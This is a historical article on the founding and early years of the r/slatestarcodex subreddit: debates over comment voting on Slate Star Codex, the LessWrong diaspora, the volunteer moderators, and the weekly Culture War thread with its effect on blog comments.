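# The founding and early history of r/slatestarcodex, 2015 to 2018

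## The blog's comment section and the founding of the subreddit

r/slatestarcodex is a forum on the website Reddit where readers of the blog Slate Star Codex discuss its posts and related subjects. One of those readers created it in February 2014, a year after the blog began. It later became known, and in some quarters notorious, for the Culture War thread, a weekly thread of political argument that ran there from 2016 until early 2019.

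The blog's author is a psychiatrist who writes under the pen name Scott Alexander. Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex* dates the launch to 12 February 2013 and lists the subjects as science, medicine (especially psychiatry), philosophy, politics and futurism. Alexander already had readers from LessWrong, a group blog and forum on human rationality that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He became a regular contributor there soon after it was founded, according to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. After starting his own blog, he posted most of his work on it. LessWrong's activity peaked in 2011–13 and fell to a low in 2016–17, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, and many of its users also read Slate Star Codex.

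On the blog, Alexander wrote the posts and readers replied in the comments. To raise a topic of their own, readers had to wait for an open thread, a recurring post where anyone could write about nearly anything.

Reddit, by contrast, is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and a name that begins with r/. Any user has been able to create one since January 2008, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit*, and a subreddit about a blog does not need the blogger's permission. The creator becomes the first moderator and can appoint others. Moderators are volunteers who can set rules, remove posts and ban users. Any member can start a discussion by submitting a link or text, and others reply in branching threads that readers can collapse. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and Reddit normally uses those votes to decide which appear near the top.

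### A crowded comment section

Slate Star Codex ran on the blogging software WordPress, and its comment section had no votes. This mattered little while there were few comments. An anonymous reader collected about 1.8 million comments from Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, for the essay Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025). The average number of comments per post started low, rose sharply during 2014 and 2015, and peaked in April 2016. It then settled at 400 to 600 for about three years. The open threads also grew. The third, in August 2014, drew 280 responses; the fourteenth, on 9 February 2015, drew 642; and the fiftieth, in May 2016, drew 899.

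Some readers emailed Alexander their comments because they doubted he would notice them among so many others. He asked them to stop in *OT14*, Slate Star Codex's open thread of February 2015. He wrote that a post could get 500 comments or more, and that if one commenter in twenty emailed him, he would get 25 emails a day and delete most of them.

Long discussions were also awkward to read. Each reply was indented beneath the comment it answered, so a long exchange ran down an ever narrower column. A reader who came back after a day could not easily tell which of several hundred comments were new. Bakkot, a LessWrong user who later became a moderator of the subreddit, wrote a browser script that highlighted every comment posted since the reader's last visit. Alexander announced it in Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 3*, likened it to the purple squares that marked comments on LessWrong, and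 asked for help building it into the blog. Commenters were delighted. One of them, Adam Casey, also wanted a way to collapse threads so that he would not have to scroll past "a five-mile-long discussion", and Bakkot replied that the script could now do that. The highlighting eventually became part of the site, and in February 2018 Alexander thanked Bakkot for "the green highlights around new comments" in Slate Star Codex's *We’ve Got Five Years, What A Surprise*.

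Alexander himself imposed a different restriction. In a capitalized postscript to an early open thread on Slate Star Codex, written when the blog had about 5,000 hits a day, he banned race and gender because discussing them there "never helps". He repeated the postscript word for word in the third open thread. By February 2015 a fellow blogger, Ozy, was running a parallel open thread on another site for those two subjects. This kept the quarrels out but also cut conversations short. When a commenter on the fourteenth open thread asked about conservatives and dysgenics (the idea that a population's inherited traits are getting worse), the user jaimeastorga2000 answered that a reply would veer "into forbidden topics" and suggested moving to Ozy's thread. Another commenter posted an article about a professor's tenure and could not tell whether the ban covered it.

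### Whether to add votes or move the discussion

Many readers thought that votes would help with the crowding, but others disliked the idea. The arguments were already well developed in August 2014, when a commenter called Shmi Nux listed those on each side in the third open thread. Votes would let readers show an author their appreciation and make the best comments easier to find. But they would also show everyone which opinions were popular, which would discourage unpopular ones, and the prospect of downvotes would put many people off writing at all. People could also cheat, because the blog allowed anonymous comments. Shmi Nux also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it.

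Shmi Nux thought a compromise could meet most of these objections. Readers would be able to like comments but not downvote them, and the totals would stay hidden. Once a post had more than 50 comments, the blog would display the top five, provided each had at least ten likes. But Shmi Nux knew of no WordPress plugin that did most of this, and another commenter, Nornagest, objected that the scheme would still reward clickbait.

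Alexander also worried that high standards could discourage writers. In the same post, he attributed LessWrong's troubles to people who had interesting but less than "maximally virtuous and important" things to say, felt bad about saying them in a place that might expect more, and went elsewhere. He feared that his own commenters might discourage him in the same way. He was not writing about votes, but his diagnosis gave some support to the people who thought downvotes would frighten writers away.

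LessWrong had votes, and some of its users proposed discussing the blog's posts there instead. The user who opened the exchange enjoyed the blog but found its comments "far worse" than LessWrong's and not worth reading, and thought the lack of votes was partly to blame. The user asked whether people would like an occasional LessWrong thread about a Slate Star Codex post. The exchange probably took place in March 2015, since one user tried the idea out on "Extremism in Thought Experiment Is No Vice", an essay Alexander published that month.

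Users disagreed even about what was wrong. One blamed politics, which Alexander wrote about far more than LessWrong did, and thought the subject made even careful people reason badly. Another had no great complaint about quality but stayed away because of the narrowing columns. That user also distrusted votes, feeling unqualified to judge many of the topics, and preferred people to agree or disagree under their own names and give reasons. A user who had been reading the blog for about a year asked how anyone was supposed to find the good comments among 400. Someone suggested Disqus, a comment service for websites that lets readers sort and rate comments. Others hated it because it loaded slowly, made it hard to keep track of what one had read, and could follow its users from site to site.

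The main objection to the plan was that it would split the conversation. One opponent did not intend to visit LessWrong for comments on a Slate Star Codex post, and predicted that most of Alexander's readers would notice only a slight drop in quality on the blog. This user also thought it was healthy for people from LessWrong to have to explain their ideas to strangers. Raemon, who supported the plan, replied that the blog's comment section was already huge and scattered over many separate exchanges, so there was little of a single conversation left to protect. A third user suggested opening LessWrong threads only after the comments on the blog had died down. One participant wondered whether to tell the blog's readers about the new threads at all, in case the average commenter came over and lowered the quality of discussion at LessWrong.

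Alexander answered through LessWrong's Facebook group. He had unofficially polled his readers about upvotes and found "what looks like a strong consensus against it". He would consider other changes if an easy WordPress plugin could make them, but somebody else would have to do anything harder. He did not mind people reposting his essays on LessWrong, except those he asked them not to repost and those he had tagged "things i will regret writing". Several users also wanted to leave out the most heated political posts. The alternatives discussed were LessWrong and Disqus, and nobody seems to have mentioned the subreddit, although it was by then a year old.

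Alexander's view of votes did not change as the threads grew. In May 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *OT50*, he wrote that he had no plans for "Reddit-style voting" because most people had told him they did not want it. Anyone who wanted it could install a script that added votes to their own view of the page. To relieve the crowding, he followed a suggestion from the commenter Douglas Knight and published open threads far more often. One would appear on the main page every second Sunday, and others would go up on Wednesdays and the remaining Sundays in a place where only people who looked for them would find them.

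This change makes the figures for comments per post harder to interpret. The anonymous reader at Astral Codex Ten suggests that commenters had a roughly fixed amount of time and spread it over more threads, which would lower the average even if nobody left. That seems a better explanation for some of the fall after April 2016 than a sudden loss of interest in the blog.

### The founding

Alexander describes the subreddit's founding in one sentence of *RIP Culture War Thread*, a Slate Star Codex post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released as audio on 23 February 2019. He writes that "several years ago" a reader of the blog made a subreddit for discussing its posts and related topics, but he does not name the reader or give a year.

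Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the subreddit's creation to 26 February 2014. Its compiler took the date from the subreddit's list of moderators, where Reddit displayed the creation time as 05:15:26 UTC. The page described r/slatestarcodex as "a community for 3 years" when the compiler viewed it in September 2017, which is consistent with that date. Reddit generated the timestamp, so it is better evidence than anyone's memory, and there is little reason to doubt it.

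The subreddit is therefore older than nearly all of the complaints about the blog's comments. When it began, the steep rise in comments had barely started, Bakkot's script was about six months away, and the LessWrong discussion was a year away. Reddit offered much of what people later asked for, including votes, collapsible threads and the ability to start a new topic at any time. These features may explain why some of those people came to use the subreddit, but they are a weak explanation for why someone created it. Alexander's account suggests only that a fan wanted a place to talk about the blog.

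The founder's handle is unknown. The list of moderators might have identified the founder, but the timeline reproduces only the date, and the list would not have included a founder who had left by 2017. The first posts are also unknown. The earliest post that Timelines Wiki cites is from 5 May 2016, more than two years after the founding, and concerns an anonymous message board for rationalists. Checking became harder in August 2025 when, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, Reddit moved to stop the Internet Archive from saving its discussion pages, comments and user profiles.

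It is also unclear when Alexander first told his readers about the subreddit. He mentions it in passing in Slate Star Codex's *OT56*, dated 14 August 2016, as something they already know about. He asked people to stop emailing him links and said they could post them in the open thread or on the subreddit, "which I definitely mine for good links".

Scott Alexander had only a small formal role in the subreddit. In the 2019 post he calls it one "which I did not create and do not own" and describes himself as an honorary moderator who occasionally removed spam the others had missed but otherwise took no active part. He says he had the title by the time the moderators confined political argument to a single thread, but not when he received it. On the blog he was in charge, and he claimed to moderate its 2,000 or more weekly comments single-handedly, although a year earlier he had thanked Bakkot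 for helping with moderation.

Alexander had a reason to stress his distance from the subreddit, because he was writing about people who had attacked him over what others posted there. But other sources support his account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *De-sneering my life* that Alexander had never been much more than "a figurehead" there. Aaronson admires the blog, so he is not a neutral witness, but the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten, still refers to an "unofficial subreddit" in *Open Thread 351*, which was written in calmer times.

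This distance may have slowed the subreddit's growth. In a later LessWrong discussion about how to reunite a scattered community, one user wrote that Alexander had tried to move people to r/slatestarcodex and that it had not worked. The user suggested that people might have disliked voting or Reddit itself, or never seen the posts, which did not appear on the blog or in the feeds they used to follow it. Another user replied that Alexander had not really tried, since he had mentioned the subreddit offhand a couple of times when he could have linked to it at the end of every article and answered comments there. A third agreed that few people had formed the habit of visiting, and thought the subreddit would grow faster if Alexander picked out its best contributions every week. The same user doubted that subreddits were much good for original writing and thought they were better for sharing links,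 which is what Alexander was using this one for in August 2016.

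## The subreddit's place beside LessWrong

When a reader created r/slatestarcodex in 2014, LessWrong was already losing the writers who had made it popular. They and their readers moved to personal blogs, Tumblr, Facebook and other sites, which people came to call the rationalist diaspora. In a 2016 passage that LessWrong reproduces, Alexander described the rationalist community as people who had met through reading LessWrong and tended to spend time together, online and sometimes in person. By then, many people who fit that description no longer used LessWrong.

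### Where LessWrong's users went

At its peak, LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013, many core members stopped posting, for several reasons according to the site's history page. The San Francisco Bay Area community had grown, and people there could talk in person. Yudkowsky shifted from community building to AI research. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, did most of its work offline. Other prominent writers started their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject suited LessWrong.

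The loss was easy to see in LessWrong's list of the top 15 contributors of the past 30 days, ranked by karma, a score that rose and fell with other users' votes. A user quoted in *LessWrong 2.0*, a post about the site's future, counted only seven people with more than 100 points. A score of 58 was enough to make the list.

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which covers answers from 24 March to 1 May, gives a fuller picture of where people had gone. LessWrong had advertised earlier surveys only on its own site. The new organizer, who used the handle ingres, invited the whole diaspora, and 3,083 people replied, about twice as many as the time before. About 85% of those who answered a question on commenting had not commented on LessWrong that year. When ingres asked which communities they were active in, 832 people chose Slate Star Codex, 353 chose LessWrong and 350 chose the rationalist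 part of Tumblr. The gap in regular readers was wider, with 1,137 for Slate Star Codex and 239 for LessWrong.

These figures probably exaggerate the blog's lead. In *HOWTO*, an account of why the 2017 survey went wrong, the organizer complained that "this time" Alexander had not linked to it. This implies that Alexander had promoted the 2016 survey, which would have brought in many of his own readers. The 2017 survey's low turnout of about 300 responses is poor evidence that the community had collapsed, since the survey lacked publicity and a faulty error message told most visitors that the site could not save their answers.

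The *EA Survey 2017 Series* also pointed to LessWrong's decline. It compared how effective altruists had found the movement with the year they joined, and described LessWrong as "a wellspring of new EAs for several years before the community faded". The survey's organizers warned that they too might have oversampled readers of Slate Star Codex.

### What people missed about a central site

In June 2015 a LessWrong user described the problem with scattering discussion across sites in *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*. Anyone could post on LessWrong, which gave newcomers with good ideas a reason to write them up, but newcomers could only comment on Slate Star Codex. The EA Forum accepted posts from everyone, but only about effective altruism. The user feared that as readers moved to Alexander's blog, promising writers would lose their audience and never start. The user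 wanted a place that kept good work from experienced writers and made it easy for new people to try writing posts.

A subreddit offers newcomers that chance, and r/slatestarcodex was by then more than a year old. But the user proposed only opening up Alexander's blog, finding more readers for the EA Forum, or changing how LessWrong selected its best posts. The subreddit was apparently not an obvious choice, even to someone who wanted an open forum for the same readers.

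Some of the replies blamed LessWrong itself. John Maxwell described starting a post with enthusiasm, thinking of the criticisms it might attract, and abandoning it within an hour. Maxwell wrote that an unpopular submission sinks out of sight on Reddit, but on LessWrong it stayed on the page as "a sort of public humiliation". Another user had mostly moved controversial opinions from LessWrong to the comments of Slate Star Codex, because the blog had no votes. Several people wanted a section with upvotes only. An opponent argued that if writers no longer risked losing points, the section would reward whatever was quick to produce and sure to please somebody, such as cat pictures.

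People also disagreed about whether the diaspora was a problem. One participant said that many former users now had Tumblr, Twitter and friends to talk to, and so felt less need to write for strangers. A longtime reader replied that there was no time to keep track of so many places and that the diaspora "makes me feel left behind". Another said that people had left for blogs and Tumblr pages they controlled, not for subreddits or new group blogs. If so, r/slatestarcodex could attract readers who wanted to talk, but it had little to offer established writers.

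### r/RationalistDiaspora

One proposed remedy was to leave the writers where they were and collect links to their work. A user suggested adding a links section to LessWrong, which already had readers, and warned that a new subreddit would struggle to attract its first users. In the same discussion, someone announced that they had just created r/RationalistDiaspora. A year later, a user who still liked the idea wrote that the subreddit "never really got traction, and is basically dead now".

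A similar project, the LessWrong Digest, had already stalled. A volunteer started it in March 2015 to share highlights from rationalists' blogs, but kept it up for only a few weeks. Projects like these needed someone to read dozens of blogs and post the results regularly before there was much of an audience. r/slatestarcodex had an easier start because its members all read the same blog, and every new essay gave them something to discuss. This difference may explain why the two subreddits later fared so differently, although in 2016 some people considered both failures.

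### Whether r/slatestarcodex had failed

That judgment came up in a LessWrong discussion that followed the 2016 survey results, probably in May or June. The user who started the discussion thought reviving LessWrong was no longer worth the effort and that volunteers should build Alexander a forum to relieve his crowded open threads.

Under the proposal's unusual voting system, Alexander would begin with five points of karma and everyone else with none. Each point would let its owner cast one upvote a day. A post that received five upvotes would appear in the blog's sidebar, and its author would gain a point. Alexander alone would therefore choose the first few writers, who would help choose the next ones, and selection would gradually pass to people who had written something good. A critic doubted that good writers would make good moderators, citing Yudkowsky as someone whose writing people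 admired more than his moderation.

The same critic cited r/slatestarcodex as a warning, which started the argument over whether Alexander had really tried to move people there. Participants suggested several causes for the subreddit's slow growth but had little evidence to choose between them.

A dislike of votes or of Reddit is a weak explanation for why people who came from LessWrong avoided the subreddit, since they had used LessWrong's votes and Reddit-style software for years. It is more plausible for people who knew only the blog, who had firmly opposed votes in Alexander's informal poll. The best test would be to ask people who commented on the blog why they avoided the subreddit.

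Poor publicity would have been an easier explanation to test. Alexander could have put the suggested link at the end of every essay for a month while the moderators tracked visitors and comments. A lasting rise would have meant that people had not known about the subreddit or had forgotten it. If visitors had come once and not returned, the problem would have been the subreddit itself.

The most general explanation was that online communities are "Schelling points", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can coordinate without talking to each other. Two people who have to meet in a city but cannot communicate will each go where they expect the other to go. Similarly, writers and readers each want to be where the other group is. A new forum has neither, so even a well-designed one can stay empty while people keep using a worse one out of habit.

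This explanation fits the early history of r/slatestarcodex, and poor publicity would have made the problem worse. But the same user thought it was the most likely reason for any online community to fail, so it does little to predict which ones will. It also doesn't explain how a forum gets its first regulars. Activity records could give it some support if they showed a long quiet period and then a rapid rise once a certain number of people were posting, though a burst of publicity might produce the same pattern.

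If the subreddit was meant to empty the blog's comment section, it failed, since blog posts continued to attract hundreds of comments each for years. But it had not had long to prove itself as a separate forum, and the users who wrote it off in 2016 turned out to be wrong.

### The relaunch of LessWrong

The people who wanted a central site eventually rebuilt LessWrong. In November 2016 Anna Salamon argued for such a site in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She thought the community could help with difficult problems, including AI safety, but only if its members could build on each other's work. They needed a place where writers could assume that everyone had read certain posts, and where others would object if someone ignored evidence already presented. She wrote that LessWrong had once been such a place and that nothing had replaced it.

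Slate Star Codex had more readers but did not meet this need. One commenter wrote that it "now dwarfs LW" and blamed LessWrong's aversion to politics for driving Alexander away. The commenter wanted a site that collected links from independent blogs, because strong writers liked their independence. Another replied that the comments on Slate Star Codex were "a case study in exactly why we don't want to discuss politics". Commenters agreed more widely that LessWrong needed one person in charge, and many supported Vaniver, already a moderator.

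The survey suggested that a revival was possible. Asked about returning to LessWrong, 557 people would consider it, another 205 would do so under certain conditions, and only 216 refused. A further 668 said they had never left, although just 353 had called themselves active there. One user suspected that the others meant they had never left the community. ingres read the conditions people had written in and found that they mainly wanted posts worth reading, which a change of software alone could not provide.

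LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 with new code and a full-time team, and began publishing Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* chapter by chapter at about the same time. Activity then recovered and stayed steady, according to the EA Forum. Because the new software and the new writing arrived together, it is hard to tell from the recovery which mattered more.

The subreddit kept a distinct role after LessWrong recovered. One person who used it years later described it as a place without much of an agenda, where people could discuss anything reasonably thoughtful, and felt that LessWrong had lost some of that quality as it focused on AI. They sometimes posted essays from their personal blog to the subreddit, usually with decent results. This is only one person's experience, but it counts against the 2016 view that subreddits were good for sharing links but not for original writing.

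### How many people used the subreddit

Claims about the subreddit's size are hard to compare because they can refer to subscribers, readers or commenters. The subscriber count includes accounts whose owners no longer visit and leaves out readers who never subscribed. Commenters are usually a small fraction of either subscribers or readers.

The best-known figure comes from rwkasten, a participant in the Culture War thread whom Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. Looking back on the thread, rwkasten wrote of "a place that boasted more than 15,000 participants", but gave no date or method of counting. The figure may have been the subreddit's subscriber count, which Reddit displayed to visitors. It is unlikely that 15,000 people had written in the thread.

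Few of the readers who answered the blog's 2017 survey commented on it regularly. Alexander received about 5,500 responses that January, and 5,335 of them included how often the person commented. According to *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), only 54 people commented about once a week and 45 many times a week, which is less than 2% in total. At that rate, 15,000 subscribers would include about 280 weekly commenters. This is a rough guide at best, because people who fill in a blog's survey differ from people who join a subreddit, and commenting may be more common on Reddit. But a few hundred regulars would be enough to produce a very busy forum.

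Alexander also asked in 2017 whether people read the subreddit, but he did not discuss the answers in his written analysis. He published the data from the 5,048 respondents who agreed to share it. Comparing the subreddit's readers with the blog's commenters would directly test the idea that people who liked one avoided the other.

The blog's audience seems to have grown over the next two years. In *SSC Survey Results 2019*, Alexander (2019) thanked 8,171 people for responding, about 50% more than in 2017. Some of the increase could be due to better publicity or an easier survey. It also doesn't show that the subreddit grew, because by then the subreddit had an audience separate from the blog's. Alexander recalled that some people who joined the Culture War thread had come from other parts of Reddit and had never heard of his blog. The subreddit could therefore grow quickly even if many of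 the blog's readers still disliked Reddit and stayed away.

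## Moderators, regular threads and the confinement of political argument

In November 2015 Alexander invited readers who disliked the blog's comment system to use the subreddit instead. He wrote in Slate Star Codex's *OT35* (2015) that it was "still around and will host parallel open threads", and that readers could post in those threads or start their own topics. The word "still" implies that he had mentioned the subreddit before. People at LessWrong later argued about whether he had really tried to move readers to the subreddit. He had plainly done so at least once, although only people who opened that week's open thread were likely to notice.

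### The moderation team

Volunteers ran the subreddit. On 7 February 2016, the blog's third anniversary, Alexander thanked six of them in Slate Star Codex's *OT42* (2016) for their work on the subreddit: Bakkot, Vulture, coderman9, heterodox_jedi, PM_ME_UR_OBSIDIAN and tailcalled. Five of the six appear, with small differences in spelling, in the list of moderators he thanked two years later, though he did not call them moderators in 2016.

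That second list, from the fifth anniversary post on Slate Star Codex in February 2018, describes a team "led by Bakkot again". The others were Vulture, coderman9, PM_ME_YOUR_OBSIDIAN, tailcalled, werttrew, utilsucks and cjet79. A commenter called nelshoy, who used the name snipawolf on Reddit, replied that Alexander had left out snipawolf and zahlman. Reddit displayed only some of the moderators and put the rest behind a link that read "And 2 Others", so Alexander had probably copied only the names he could see. snipawolf admitted to neglecting the job but thought zahlman deserved credit.

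With those two, the team had ten members, not counting Alexander. Fewer of them worked on the political thread. In 2019 Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that six volunteers moderated it every day. By then the team had changed again. He called baj2235 the "arch-moderator" and named ZorbaTHut as another leading figure, but neither was on the 2018 list, even after snipawolf's corrections. They probably joined during the following year.

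Much of the moderators' work was routine. Alexander mentions removing spam, bots, racial slurs, abuse and people who were only trying to provoke. The moderators also decided which posts were too political for the main page and sent their authors to the weekly thread. In 2018 Alexander thanked the moderators for "wading through all of your horrible offensive opinions".

### The rules and their dates

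The subreddit's later rules are a poor guide to its early ones. By late 2024, the rules in its sidebar called for comments to be at least two of true, necessary and kind, and for users to be charitable and to offer more evidence the more partisan or inflammatory a claim was. Another rule read, "Culture war topics are forbidden." That rule cannot date from 2016 to 2018, when the subreddit had a thread for those topics. The others may be older, but the 2024 sidebar does not show when they were adopted.

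In November 2015 users could start topics freely, as Alexander's invitation shows. From 2016 they had to discuss culture war topics in a single thread, and the moderators were still enforcing that restriction in February 2018.

The only description of how people argued inside the thread is Alexander's, from 2019. He praised "a unique rule-set" that encouraged people to understand and persuade their opponents instead of shouting at them or shaming them. He described the aim of the rules but not what earned a warning or a ban.

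In the thread's successor on The Motte, *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 24, 2023* (2023) opens with a notice that the term "culture war" is "vaguely defined" but basically means controversial issues that divide people along set tribal lines. The notice includes a request to favor light over heat. Bakkot had used the same image to describe the moderators' aims on r/slatestarcodex, so the goal probably goes back to the original thread even if the wording does not. The term was probably vague then too, because no short definition could settle every case. Someone had to judge, for example, whether a post about a study of sex differences was science or politics.

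### What people posted

Alexander writes that once political arguments had their own thread, most of the other threads "went back to being about cognitive science and medicine" and other less divisive topics. These were also among the blog's main subjects.

In 2015, people could use the parallel open threads for questions and links too minor for a separate post. The subreddit had a version of these in late 2024, a monthly discussion thread whose introduction compared it to the blog's open threads. It is unclear whether such threads ran continuously between those dates.

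Participants also collected the best writing from the political thread, because a good comment could be buried among thousands of others and everyone moved to a new page each week. baj2235 occasionally compiled a "Quality Contributions Catch-Up Thread", and Alexander, who rarely read the political thread itself, said he benefited from it. He also liked a weekly roundup of social science studies. One participant he quoted, yrrosimyarin, called the best-of roundup "an absolute must-read every week". Another, TheEgosLastStand, wanted to turn the selections into a book, a wiki or a library arranged by subject. The roundups made the thread look better than it was, since their compilers chose the best comments, but they let people who disliked the arguments read the good writing that came out of them.

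### How political argument got its own thread

According to Alexander, the topics that provoked the strongest emotions "started taking over" the subreddit. He lists Trump, gender, race, and the communist and fascist menaces, and considers this normal for a forum. The moderators then "decreed" that all discussion of these topics should go into one thread, so that people who didn't want to read it could avoid it.

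The anonymous reader who reviewed the blog's comments for Astral Codex Ten in 2025 gives a different account, in which Alexander himself asked in February 2016 for culture war topics to be confined to a single thread on the subreddit.

The date is probably about right, because Alexander wrote in February 2019 that the thread had run for three years, which puts its start in early 2016. In his anniversary post of 7 February 2016, he thanked the people who worked on the subreddit but did not mention the new arrangement, so if he made a request that month, he made it later or elsewhere.

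The moderators imposed the restriction, and Alexander may have prompted it, but his role cannot be confirmed without the original announcement. The accounts are compatible, because he could have made a request that the moderators then turned into a rule. He was already an honorary moderator, and the restriction resembles his earlier ban on race and gender in the blog's open threads, which left Ozy's parallel thread for those topics. Alexander gave his account in 2019, when he was under attack over the thread and had a reason to play down his part. The reviewer had no such reason, but was writing nine years after the event.

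Judging by later discussions on the blog, the restriction did not apply there, though the reviewer's wording could suggest that it did. Blog readers could therefore argue about politics without moving to the subreddit. In May 2016, commenters on the fiftieth open thread argued about Trump's working-class support and the case for voting for a third party. The first comment on Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 59.75* (2016), from that October, asked whether Republicans were more open than Democrats to presidential candidates with no political experience. The blog's old ban on discussing race and gender also seems to have lapsed before the subreddit's thread began. Slate Star Codex's *OT33* (2015) invited people to post about anything they wanted, with no exceptions, and the second comment was about interracial dating and cultural appropriation.

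### What happened inside the thread

Alexander had expected the restriction to calm the political discussions, but it "kick-started" them. The thread was soon getting thousands of comments a week, some from Reddit users who did not know the blog. He writes that it became its own community, with different norms and members from the rest of the subreddit.

He doesn't explain why this happened, but the weekly thread itself is a likely reason. When political posts were scattered across the subreddit, someone who wanted an argument had to wait for a suitable one to appear. The thread provided a new place to argue every week and people to argue with. It also gathered the people who enjoyed such arguments and separated them from most of those who would have complained.

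The subjects soon went well beyond the ones that had caused the trouble. Alexander's examples include socialist arguments for and against open borders, the politics of carbon taxes in Washington state, and evangelical Christian feminism. People also compared the monastic Rule of St. Benedict with modern codes of conduct, and discussed the political scientist Edward Banfield's neoconservative view of class and the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's Marxist view of consumerism. Alexander picked these examples because he admired them, so they are weak evidence of what an average week was like, and he also acknowledged "the usual flame wars, point-scoring, and fanatics". Subjects like monastic rules seem unlikely to have needed confining. People apparently took them to the thread because they would find others there willing to discuss them at length.

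Bakkot reported "several thousand posts" in the thread "every single week". The whole blog received 2,000 or more comments a week in 2019, so this one subreddit thread was probably busier than all the blog's posts together. At 3,000 comments a week, the thread would have produced about 156,000 in a year. The reviewer counted roughly 1.8 million comments on Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten over about twelve years, or about 150,000 a year.

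Few people probably read the whole thread. Reddit let readers show the most popular, newest or most disputed comments first, and Alexander suspected that people who sorted differently came away with different impressions of the thread. Someone who read only the roundups would have had a different impression too.

### What it cost the moderators

Alexander and Bakkot disagreed about how hard the thread was to run. In his 2019 post, Alexander wrote that "it's very easy to moderate comment sections" and that he had found half a dozen excellent volunteers without trying. He thought the difficulty came afterwards, when outsiders attacked the host for the polite but offensive opinions that remained.

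Bakkot, who led the volunteers, had already given a less cheerful account to the people rebuilding LessWrong. The comment is undated but was probably written in 2017, since it concerns "LW 2.0", the site that relaunched late that year. Bakkot advised them to ban culture war topics altogether, explaining that such conversations could be fun but took disproportionate work to keep "the light / heat ratio decent (or indeed > 0)". Bakkot added that they tended to dominate any larger conversation they entered, and that people already had enough other places for them.

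Bakkot said discussions in the subreddit's own thread were "a lot less bad" than those on the wider internet, and that the moderators did "a pretty good job" of keeping politics inside it. But he said both required a lot of active moderation, and that the thread still "absolutely affects the tone of the rest of the subreddit".

Bakkot is the better source on how much work moderation took, since Alexander was only an honorary moderator. The two may also have had different tasks in mind. Deleting a slur takes a few seconds, but it takes far longer to follow an argument between two articulate people who dislike each other, decide whether one of them has stopped arguing in good faith, and defend that decision publicly.

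Alexander's and Bakkot's views of the effect on the rest of the subreddit are easier to reconcile. Alexander says that the other threads returned to other subjects, and Bakkot says that their tone still suffered. Both can be true, since a discussion of antidepressants can stay on its subject and still turn hostile, especially if some participants have spent the week fighting over immigration. Bakkot does not say how the tone spread, and this explanation assumes that many people used both parts of the subreddit. Alexander's remark that the thread had different members suggests that the overlap was limited, though a small overlap might have been enough for regular users to notice a change in tone. The confinement therefore seems to have been better at keeping political subjects out of other threads than at keeping those threads civil.

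### Whether the thread drained the blog's comments

Comments per post on Slate Star Codex fell in 2016 and did not regain their peak on that blog. The new thread for political argument had opened on another site a few months earlier, and the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten considered whether it had also drawn people away. The reviewer called this the "most common-sense explanation" but rejected it.

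The main objection is the timing. The reviewer collected comments from 2,460 posts on the two blogs and calculated a monthly average. The average rose through February and March 2016, peaked in April and began to drop only in May. It should have fallen in February or March if the thread had pulled commenters away as soon as it opened. Comments also did not increase after February 2019, when the thread left r/slatestarcodex and its users might have returned to the blog.

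Alexander's own complaints fit this timing. Slate Star Codex's *OT49* (2016), dated 8 May, appeared three months after the reported confinement, and in it he was still looking for ways to cope with too many comments. One idea was a permanent tab leading to a hidden open thread, which a bot would replace with a new one whenever it reached 1,000 comments. He asked whether anyone would like to program this.

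The words people used in the blog's comments give a little more evidence. The reviewer listed terms that might get someone into trouble at work, such as those beginning with "feminis" or "immigra", and counted the comments that contained at least one. Usually about 9% did, and the share seems to have peaked in 2016 or 2017. If the subreddit had taken over the blog's most heated subjects, the share should have fallen from early 2016. The reviewer considered this measure weak, partly because the search for words beginning with "trans" also picked up "transport" and "transparent". Use of "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", usually an insult for left-wing activists) did decline, but only after peaking in April 2016.

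The reviewer preferred a combination of two other causes. Open threads had gone from one a fortnight to two a week, which spread people's attention more thinly. The second cause was Donald Trump's rise. The reviewer suggested that commenters had built up good habits for arguing about gender and related subjects, often by following the example of Alexander's essays, but that Trump's rise then made such arguments national news and crowded out the old ones. About 11% of comments mentioned Trump in January 2017, while "SJW" had never appeared in more than about 1.2%. Alexander wrote relatively little about Trump, so commenters had less of an example to follow.

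Some readers thought the schedule was enough to explain the change. One of them pointed out in the discussion of the review at Astral Codex Ten that people moved to each new open thread and stopped checking the old one. With four times as many threads, more discussions would end early and more comments would go unanswered. The reviewer replied that the same pattern appeared, with more noise, when open threads were excluded from the data. This rules out the possibility that the additional, quieter threads had simply lowered the average. But the new schedule could still have changed how people behaved on every other post. The reviewer could think of no way to distinguish this explanation from the theory that included Trump without another large change in how often open threads appeared.

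The evidence for Trump's influence is thin. The reviewer conceded that the fall in "SJW" matched the rise in mentions of Trump no better than it would have matched the rise of other fashionable words, such as "Harambe", a gorilla shot at a zoo in May 2016. The theory was also meant to explain changes in other measures of quality, but some of those, including comment length, peaked in 2017, a year too late for a break in April 2016.

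The schedule is a better explanation, but it can hardly account for the fall in May, the first month of the decline. According to Alexander's announcement on Slate Star Codex, the new system began on 25 May, so it affected only the last week of the month. Some of the fall in May may have been a return to normal after an unusual April, when Alexander was traveling and published fewer posts than in any other month. The same number of commenters spread over fewer posts would raise the average per post.

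The average could have fallen even if people were writing as much as before, because open threads had become more frequent. The fiftieth open thread, one of the last on the old fortnightly schedule, drew 899 responses. *Open Thread 59.75*, a hidden midweek thread in October, drew 813. If those figures were typical, the open threads were attracting more than three times as many comments a week as before, even though each thread was slightly smaller. Two threads are too few to establish this, and the second appeared a month before a presidential election, which may have raised its count.

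The timing makes a sudden exodus of blog commenters in February 2016 unlikely, but they might have moved gradually to the political thread over the following year, since it needed time to build an audience. Comments on the blog rose in March and April, but the blog's growth could have hidden early losses.

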